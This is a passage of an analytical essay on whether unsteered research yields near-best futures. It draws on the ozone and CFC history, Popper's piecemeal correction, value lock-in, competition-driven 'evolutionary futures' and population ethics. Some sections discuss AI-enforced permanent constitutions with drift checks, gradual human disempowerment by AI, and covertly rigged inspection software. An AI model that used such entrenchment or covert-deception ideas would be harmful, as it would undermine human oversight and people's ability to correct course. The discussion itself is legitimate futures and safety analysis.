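If researchers develop a danger before its remedy, or fail to see that it is a danger, the optimist can still hope that people will notice the mistake and correct it before it becomes permanent. This fourth premise has distinguished supporters, though most of them were thinking about how to govern a free society, not about the far future.

### The case for small steps

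In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for *piecemeal engineering*, which means changing one institution at a time to reduce some definite evil. He opposed rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. A government that introduces unemployment insurance can see how well it works and adjust it. If a government changes property, schools, farms and courts all at once and a famine follows, nobody can tell which change caused it. Popper also thought that rebuilding a society hurts so many people for so long that those in charge have to ignore many complaints, and they end up suppressing reasonable ones too. He valued democracy largely because it lets people remove their rulers without bloodshed.

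The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials can't weigh every policy against every value, so they compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do. This leaves out a lot, but he claimed that a value neglected by one agency is usually a major concern of another. For example, a wildlife agency will consider a marsh that a highways department may ignore. He wrote that "almost every interest has its watchdog," but admitted that some watchdogs are weak and that one agency might destroy a value before another could protect it.

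Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything until they have shown that it will do no harm. Since nobody can show this in advance, the rule would stop people from learning. It would also preserve old dangers that the new technology might have removed. Wildavsky preferred trial and error, which he saw as accepting small dangers to avoid large ones.

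The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics allow. In his view, problems are inevitable, but all of them can be solved. He doesn't think slowing the growth of knowledge would make anyone safe, because unforeseen problems will arrive anyway. His claim depends on a society keeping its means of correcting errors. The online introduction *what is lock in* summarises his contrast between dynamic societies, whose values keep improving, and static ones, whose values stay the same for long periods.

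The optimist needs to show that people will solve their problems in time, which doesn't follow from Deutsch's claim about what they could solve. A disease may be curable in principle even if every patient dies before anyone finds the cure.

People can correct a harm only if somebody notices it, somebody who minds is able to complain, the complaint is forceful enough to make those responsible change course, and the harm is still reversible when they do. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, people correct about 66% of harms. This might be enough for ordinary mistakes. But suppose humanity makes ten mistakes that would each ruin the long-run future if nobody corrected them. With a 90% chance of correcting each one, the chance of correcting all ten is about 35%. Raising it to 90% would require about a 99% chance for each mistake.

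### CFCs and the ozone layer

People who expect mistakes to be corrected in time often point to the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors under Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. Earlier refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs weren't poisonous, didn't burn and hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams too.

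In the early 1970s James Lovelock, using a sensitive detector he had invented, found a CFC in the air far out over the Atlantic. He wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland then asked what eventually happens to such stable molecules. In 1974 they warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle:

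Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within five years, but producers disputed the theory, and other uses kept growing. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% in a decade, a loss now known as the ozone hole. Existing models had predicted a slow loss of a few percent, because they left out reactions on icy clouds near the poles. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

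Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The treaty at first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop. Every country has ratified the treaty. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

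The ozone layer is healing slowly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish an official assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 edition projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep their policies in place. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes more recent research suggesting that industrial emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. If the 2022 projections hold, the whole episode will last about 136 years, including 44 before anyone published a warning.

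The ozone case supports the optimist in one important way, because the scientists involved weren't directed to look for the danger. Molina and Rowland studied refrigerants because the problem interested them, which is how Polanyi thought scientists should choose their work. Farman's team found the ozone hole through routine measurements.

But people were also "extremely lucky" with the chemistry, according to Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland. In his Nobel lecture, he pointed out that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He reckoned that bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. He thought using those compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

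The more harmful a chemical is, the less time there is to discover the harm and respond. If use of a chemical doubles every seven years, one that is ten times as harmful reaches the same level of damage roughly 23 years earlier. The ozone hole that Farman's team reported in 1985 would then have appeared around 1962, twelve years before Molina and Rowland's warning. Refrigeration engineers had no reason to consider this difference in harm when they chose between chlorine and bromine.

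Protecting the ozone layer also required a treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that if CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Researchers could identify the danger, but governments had to make producers stop, restrict trade with countries that refused to join and help poorer countries pay for alternatives. The optimist can fairly call this ordinary correction, since governments banned a product after learning that it did harm and didn't try to steer research as a whole. But then the premise that mistakes are corrected in time depends on governments agreeing whenever a harm crosses borders.

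Governments had unusually good reasons to agree about ozone. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. The people harmed by ozone loss included voters in rich countries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in 2007 that, on official American estimates, the United States would have gained much more than it spent by cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so.

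Complaints had less force against another of Midgley's inventions, leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and within a few years public health experts warned that the exhaust would poison people. The lead industry then paid for much of the research on the question. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Lindblom later argued, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), that companies have a privileged position in politics because governments depend on them for jobs and growth.

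Even the ozone treaty has needed repeated corrections. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries agreed to cut HFC use by 80% by 2047, which could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The original treaty also exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

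Popper could take these repairs as a success for his method, since governments made a modest change, watched the results and adjusted. But the method depends on continued monitoring. The 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in decades and the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years, although little had changed except the weather. The 2026 hole would have been one or two million square miles larger if the air had held as much of the harmful chemicals as in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Only long records can separate the trend from good and bad years, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. Official reports can't replace such measurements. KT Press describes a discrepancy between the emissions that countries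 report of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the amount that monitoring stations find in the atmosphere.

### Victims who can't object

People worried about skin cancer could write to newspapers and vote. Popper and Lindblom both rely on people being able to complain in such ways, so their arguments are much weaker when the victims of a mistake can't.

In chicken breeding, for example, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reported in 2014 that chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as chickens of a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. This is an extraordinary success by the standards of the breeding programs. But Toby Knowles and colleagues had found in 2008 that more than a quarter of British meat chickens had difficulty walking by about six weeks of age. Lame chickens can show distress, but they depend on people to object for them.

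Some people campaign on animals' behalf. Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) led to an official British inquiry into factory farming, and the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. Lindblom could count such campaigners as watchdogs. Yet people now slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, several times as many as when Harrison wrote. Campaigners' influence depends on how much other people care about animals, which need not depend on how much the animals suffer.

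If digital minds are possible, mistakes in how they are treated could be hard to detect. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI arrives will be AI, and that their makers will be able to choose what those beings want. He imagines a dictatorship that doesn't need to watch its citizens because it has designed them to support it. An observer could then learn little from the beings' contentment about whether they were treated well. Complaints might not help either, since a program that has learned from human writing could complain eloquently without feeling anything. People would need a theory of which minds can suffer and from what, and no such theory is widely accepted.

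People who aren't born yet can't complain, so a few countries have appointed officials to speak for them. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse five years later. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general office in 2012. The 1987 ozone treaty did benefit future people, but mainly because people alive at the time wanted the same protection.

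A future may fall far short of the best without hurting anyone. If humanity settles into a pleasant civilisation worth 0.05, most of the loss is good things that never happen. MacAskill notes that such failures are often much subtler than catastrophes. Popper aimed his method of piecemeal correction at evils because he thought people could agree about existing suffering more easily than about an ideal society. The method can therefore support the weaker claim that the future will be better than today, but it gives little reason to expect a score of 0.9.

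Deutsch would presumably answer that a dynamic society criticises its values along with everything else, and so could discover what it was missing. It might, as long as its members want to look for what they are missing and can still change course.

### Mistakes that last

No one would be left to learn from human extinction. The small dangers Wildavsky describes help people prepare for large ones only when the two are similar, as when a town learns from minor floods where to build its walls. A danger like Bostrom's black ball might give no such warning. A long record of successful correction is also weak evidence about fatal errors, because people can record only the errors they survive.

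MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that something would replace us is 75%. Preventing extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as if nothing would replace us, assuming the replacements were as good as we are. He suspects that most readers will think they would be worse. In any case, the optimist means that people will correct their own mistakes, not that another civilisation will replace them in a hundred million years.

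Humanity could also survive but lose the ability to change course. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. The definition covers a world that keeps changing within narrow limits, and one whose rulers could change it but never will.

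A natural objection is that nearly all past attempts at permanence failed. China's First Emperor declared that his dynasty would last ten thousand generations, and it fell after about fifteen years. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve. MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He argues that the causes of past upheavals may come to an end:

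| What has upset rulers' plans | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Longer lives, or copies of rulers' minds on computers |
| Later generations want something else | Designing the preferences of AI systems and children |
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | AI that enforces a fixed constitution |
| People change their minds | Technology that lets people fix their own beliefs |
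| New inventions shift the balance of power | Reaching the point where nothing important is left to invent |
| Foreign rivals attack or compete | A single world power, or territory that is very easy to defend |

The fixed constitution is the most detailed of these mechanisms. A dominant government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI control of the police and armed forces. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed. Since the working AGI might change as it learned, the government could occasionally reload the original to check for drift. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant in the US Constitution.

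A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how fast the danger to the regime declines. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty and 2.5% in the next forty, and the risk keeps halving as the periods double. It then has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk is 1% every year, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

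Historical regimes look most like the last case, so the argument for lock-in has to be that new technology would make the risk of collapse fall quickly and keep falling. This is plausible for some causes of collapse, such as the death of a ruler, but harder to judge for causes nobody has thought of. The regime would also have to build an AGI that kept its goals for millennia, and a mistake in the design could undo the plan. Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but he admitted in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that his main earlier treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

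The historical record is also less reassuring than the fall of so many dynasties suggests, because rulers have often destroyed what they opposed even though they rarely preserved what they wanted. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and it hasn't come back even though Innocent's own political order is long gone.

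Some research programs could weaken the process of correction by succeeding. Biologists who study ageing hope to give people longer, healthier lives, which would be an enormous benefit. But longer lives could also slow moral progress, especially if the people in power were among those who lived longest. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. Similarly, engineers who make AI systems follow instructions reliably would remove one limit on tyrants, which is that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to obey.

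People who want to protect society's ability to correct mistakes could try to use the same tools. An AI that enforced a constitution might guarantee free elections, open debate and the right to amend nearly everything else. Popper and Deutsch would have some reason to welcome this, since both want societies to keep their means of finding errors. But the AI's designers would have to get these guarantees right the first time, because nobody could amend them later.

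## Whether competition leaves anyone able to choose

Competition could take choices away from later generations, as a constitution that nobody can amend would. This could happen without any ruler, if everyone had to adopt whatever practice wins. A state or firm that turns down a useful capability may lose to one that accepts it, much as teams racing to build a dangerous technology give up safety to avoid being overtaken. This threatens the optimist's fifth premise, that people keep the power to choose how to use the capabilities they gain from research.

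Competition could lead to what Guive Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. The definition depends on what people would have chosen beforehand. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that the inhabitants of such a future would probably approve of it, since many arrangements work better when the people involved like them.

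### How farming displaced foraging

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers get more food from a given area than foragers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win conflicts over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose it for humanity.

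A group that grows slightly faster than its rivals will eventually outnumber them if the advantage lasts. Suppose farmers begin as 1% of a region's people and their numbers grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the foragers'. They will be half the population after about 4,600 years and 99% after about 9,200, even if no forager ever prefers farming.

Later research supports parts of this account. Ancient DNA shows that the first farmers in most of Europe descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, as we would expect if farmers expanded at the foragers' expense. But in 2016 Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues reported that the first farmers of the southern Levant and of Iran's Zagros Mountains each descended from local foragers. Foragers there seem to have taken up farming themselves.

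The evidence on health is fairly good. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their genes would predict. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. But James Wood and colleagues warned in 1992 that a skeleton with signs of illness may belong to someone strong enough to survive a disease that killed others before it marked their bones.

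Farming also spread less steadily than Assadi's summary suggests. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow stress that many societies farmed a little for centuries or gave it up. People in Britain largely stopped growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept cattle and pigs. So competition is a good explanation of how farming came to dominate Europe, but a poor one of why anyone started. Nobody knows what the foragers would have chosen, because they left no written records.

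The example still fits research uncomfortably well. People who bred better wheat succeeded as plant breeders, but their success helped spread a way of life that was worse for many who lived it.

### What competition could do to the future

Farming's victory didn't permanently determine how societies worked, because the Industrial Revolution later transformed farming societies. But there may eventually be nothing left to invent, as Bostrom's completion conjecture allows. New technology would then no longer change which practices win, and the winning practices might stay dominant indefinitely.

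Competition can also change the competitors. Whales lost their feet because feet no longer helped them. Digital minds, if they are possible, could lose traits much faster, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and edit the rest. If somebody later managed to stop the competition, the minds that chose the future would already have the values that helped them win.

Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that evolution won't necessarily go on producing better things, even though it led from bacteria to people. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds remain conscious but work all the time, with no room for play, humour or friendship. He suggested that some of our pleasures survived because they signal health and skill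 to mates and allies, and that future minds might find more efficient ways to signal these qualities. He thought that if such outcomes are the default, avoiding them would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

Whether the workers in such a world would be unhappy is a further question. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to answer it by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families.

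*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a blog essay, is the popular statement of these fears. It describes situations in which competitors sacrifice everything else they value to whatever they compete on. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen examples in the essay. One is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution. Every owner has this incentive, so without an agreement they all pollute and earn nothing.

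The blog Nintil replies that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the result would change if they were only 95% selfish. In the fish farm example it wouldn't, at least if 95% selfish means valuing another owner's dollar at five cents. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999, which he would count as about $50. He would leave the filter on only if he valued each of their dollars at about 30 cents or more. But mild concern for others could help if it made owners willing to punish anyone who switched off a filter.

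### Settling the stars in a hurry

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a much larger example. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", most of which may die on the way. Since nothing can outrun light, latecomers can't easily catch up, and the settlers who advance fastest come to dominate the frontier. In simplified form, their strategy is to

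maximise x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1,

where x is the distance a seed travels, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. The condition N/A ≥ 1 means that each colony must found at least one more on average, or its line dies out.

Suppose two groups send seeds ten light years at a time at half the speed of light, so each trip takes twenty years. One group launches new seeds a hundred years after each landing, while the other first spends a thousand years building a good society. The hasty group needs 12,000 years to cross a thousand light years and the other needs 102,000, so the hasty group gets almost every star on the way.

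Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He wrote partly to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens. He lists several things the model leaves out, including coordination between colonies and slower waves of settlers with different values. The omission of coordination is important, since Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

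Selection also needs many generations, and Hanson's settlers go through many because they travel in short hops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlement over very long distances takes few generations and so might lead to different strategies. If a civilisation sent ships straight to distant galaxies, competition would have much less time to change the people on board.

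Carl Shulman raised another difficulty on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined "Locusts", who care only about expanding, competing with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people. The Eudaimonians can do nearly as well by expanding first and making people happy afterwards. In the example above, the second group could launch its seeds after a hundred years, as its rival does, and then build its good society. This would delay that society by a century, which is very little in the life of a star.

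This is a good reply to the idea that competition must reward people who value nothing but competing. It works only if settlers can hold a system once they turn to other things, and if their descendants still want happy lives after many generations of behaving like Locusts.

### Three ways to escape competition

Shulman's settlers need a *strong defensive advantage* so that they can ignore competitors without losing their territory. Assadi thinks this is one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The others are a *world government*, which could ban practices that help people compete but that nobody wants, and *strong multilateral coordination*, which would let states or other groups agree to hold back.

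No government has ever ruled the world. One could arise by agreement, or by conquest if a country grew much faster than its rivals. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could shape nearly all the time that life on Earth has left. Concentrating so much power would also be dangerous.

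People sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder because they can't easily bind themselves to an agreement. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might then use its gains to demand more.

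Technology might help countries keep their treaties. Assadi suggests that they could deposit money that they would lose by cheating, or jointly build machines that enforce the terms. But rivals can hide tricks in shared machines. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write nuclear weapon inspection software that looked legitimate but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material as real.

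Foragers on the Andaman Islands had a strong defensive advantage for thousands of years because farmers lacked the ships to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but by then competition may already have changed whoever lives in them.

Assadi puts the conditions together in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

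He offers no estimates, so all the numbers in the table are invented.

| Outlook | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate doubt about each condition | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 29% |
| Strong doubt about each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Near certainty about defence | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| Fair confidence in each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

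The figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 10% chance that it doesn't would lower the 29% in the first row to about 26%. Assadi concludes that dismissing the danger requires a specific set of highly confident beliefs. This seems slightly too strong, since 80% confidence in each condition brings the bound below 1% in the last row. Still, it is hard to see what would justify 80% confidence that states will coordinate well without a world government.

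The formula gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else people could avoid one, but there are at least two ways. One is that competition might happen to lead where people wanted to go anyway, and then the future wouldn't fit his definition. He says in the interview that his main concern is whether anyone can choose, so it is safer to read the 29% as a lower bound on the chance that nobody can. If competition has an 80% chance of leading somewhere unwanted, the chance of an evolutionary future as he defines it is at least 24%.

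Weaker versions of the conditions might also be enough in combination. For example, a treaty against only the most harmful practices could work if territory were also fairly hard to attack. The formula misses such cases because it treats each condition as wholly present or wholly absent.

An optimist about research could accept a world government or a strong treaty that restricted how armies and companies use discoveries but left laboratories alone. But someone would then have to take responsibility for the overall outcome once the discoveries were made.

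### Losing influence by degrees

People might also lose control without losing any contest. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an ideology spreads only if people pass it on. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, every employer and ministry has a reason to use it, and fewer institutions depend on keeping people content.

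When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to change the rules for those companies. Many separate research programs could each deliver what their customers asked for and together leave people with hardly any influence, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

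In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their AI advisers whether they were losing control and what to do about it. But good advice doesn't remove competitive pressure. An adviser might correctly tell a company that everyone would be better off if all companies kept human staff, but the company would still lose money if it were the only one to keep them. Greenblatt's reply is much stronger if AI advisers also help people reach agreements they can enforce.

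Others answer that people could own the AI systems and live on the income, as shareholders do now. Shareholders have influence without working for the companies they own. But owners rely on governments to protect their property, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might stop protecting it.

Kulveit and his co-authors explain convincingly why each step would be tempting, but they have less evidence that people would fail to stop while still holding votes, property and armies.

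### Whether anyone could learn to steer

People may also get better at choosing. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) describe history as a succession of blind forces, in which physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to culture. Humans can look ahead, but so far they steer well only on small and medium scales, as when they construct a building or run a vaccination campaign. The world today is probably not very close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

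Steering the future on the largest scale would take a sufficiently powerful person or group that could foresee new forces, cared about the long run and could coordinate well enough to act. Humanity now falls far short on all of these. But once such a group existed, it could stop new forces from displacing it, so the change might be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think this change is very likely to happen at some point. A well-informed democracy or many factions that bargain well could fill the role, so it needn't mean a single ruler. A dictator or an AI system could also fill it, so the change might not go well.

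AI could help people shape the future by negotiating many more agreements than they have time for, or by inspecting a rival's laboratory without revealing its secrets. But *The Choice Transition* also describes how AI could leave less room for choice. A company today can make money and still follow its owners' values, partly because its competitors employ people with consciences and can't expand at will. Competitors run by AI might not be limited in either way.

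The Choice Transition would therefore rescue the fifth premise only if it came early enough. If it came after long competition between digital minds, the group that took control might want things that almost nobody today would choose. And if people also began steering research, the outcome would no longer support the strong claim, which is about research that nobody steers.

### Whether the pressure will return

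Competition doesn't seem to control us very tightly now. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help them compete. People keep old religions and constitutions, and choose to have few children. If practices like these can last despite putting people at a competitive disadvantage, competition may be weaker than Assadi fears.

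In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi describes Hanson's idea that we live in a "dreamtime", a temporary period in which economies grow faster than populations and people can afford habits that would ruin a subsistence farmer. He says it might end because, given fixed laws of nature, there is probably a best way to do most tasks, so technical progress must eventually slow down. If population kept growing, income per person would then fall. For example, if people started with twenty times what they need to survive, and population grew by 1% a year while total output stayed constant, they would be back at subsistence in about 300 years.

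This argument is weakest for population growth, since birth rates have been falling in most of the world. Some people expect groups with large families, such as the Amish, to eventually reverse this, but Assadi considers the question open. The argument is stronger for digital minds, because anyone with enough hardware could copy them.

Rapid technical change may also protect us, because a new invention can remove a practice's advantage before the practice has spread far. In the farming example, a practice that began with a 1% share and grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than its rival took about 4,600 years to reach half the population. If an invention had removed its advantage after fifty years, its share would have reached only 1.05%. This protection, too, would end if there were nothing left to invent, and it would be weaker among digital minds, which could copy a successful practice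 almost at once.

A more hopeful argument is that competition will favour foresight. Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, observes in *Long Views Are Coming* that organisations can now manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at longer ones. Any that learned to plan over centuries would have an advantage, so he expects them to dominate eventually. He calls this a "race to the top" because each country, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead, so neglect of the distant future would end without any agreement between them.

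Hanson admits that such planners might still fight over the future or fail to coordinate, and that he is wary of creating powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living people. His own model of space settlement gives another reason for caution, because its settlers are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, yet they still use up the cosmic commons. Planning far ahead helps people get what they want, whether or not what they want is good.

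### An unchosen future could still be good

Assadi's definition doesn't imply that an evolutionary future would be bad. Unplanned competition produced much of the present world, which contains many good things. Hanson thinks that a crowded, fiercely competitive society of digital minds might not be so bad. Alexander strongly disagrees in a passage included in Slate Star Codex Abridged. He expects competitors who can edit minds to remove whatever isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies.

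Even if competition were severe enough to punish every wasted hour, as Alexander assumes, some pleasures might survive because they make people work better. Such a future could easily contain more good than bad, which is one of the optimist's weaker claims. But the strong claim holds only if the practices that win are almost exactly the ones that create the most value. Assadi accepts that winning and creating value may be correlated, since competition has produced much good, but he sees no reason to expect the correlation to be perfect.

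## How narrow the range of near-best futures is

Losing control of the future to competition would do little harm if nearly every likely future were excellent. The first half of the optimist's sixth premise is that near-best futures are common, so a free and prosperous humanity would probably reach one without trying to.

### Why the target can look easy

The obvious candidate for a near-best future is common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live in freedom, abundance and peace. *Easygoing liberalism* is Moorhouse and MacAskill's name for the view that such a world is at least mostly-great, because what matters is that people can live the lives they want. Someone can hold this view and still think the present world is terrible. MacAskill compares the present world to someone with severe chronic pain who is otherwise happy with their life. Their life may be poor now, but a good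 drug would make it close to ideal. Research programs often find such drugs, so easygoing liberalism fits well with optimism about uncoordinated research.

The view also fits common intuitions. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse (posting as "finm") report a strong intuition that a guarantee of common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of the best possible future. If that intuition is right, common-sense utopia scores above 0.1.

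They think this intuition is mistaken. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives nearly ideal, then find more to want once they have it. We may be making the same error about whole societies. But this pattern could also support the intuition, since people who have grown used to a comfort may be undervaluing it.

History is harder to reconcile with optimism. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay by a member of Forethought's staff, points out that no past society has been close to the best it could be. Past societies were also poor and ignorant, so this alone wouldn't tell us much about a rich one. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that slavery and the subjugation of women came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a lack of resources, and that often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. More wealth doesn't automatically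 correct moral mistakes like these.

### Three mistakes that people might not notice

The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might have chosen the wrong population size. Suppose they can support either 100 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is worth five times as much. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value if its wellbeing is above some positive level and subtracts value if it is below. If that level is 10, the smaller population is worth 9 trillion and the larger one is worth −50 trillion. So the larger population is better on the total view but worse than extinction on the critical-level view, even though everyone in it is glad to be alive.

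Further research might not settle the matter. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of several principles that each seem obvious.

A second possible mistake is treating digital minds wrongly. If people own them like any other software, they may be much worse off than they could have been. Even if they enjoy their work, owning them might be wrong in itself, and switching them off might count as killing them. But giving them full rights could be a mistake too. A digital population that started at one million and doubled every year would outnumber ten billion humans within fourteen years and could outvote them. If something about human values is especially important, being outvoted could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

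People might also misunderstand what makes a life go well. *Hedonists* think that only the quality of conscious experience matters. Supporters of *objective-list* theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and *preference-satisfactionists* think that people do well when they get what they want. At present these theories mostly have the same practical implications, since money, health and education improve lives according to all of them. MacAskill suggests that this agreement is unsurprising, because philosophers fitted the theories to similar intuitions about familiar lives. The theories could still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones.

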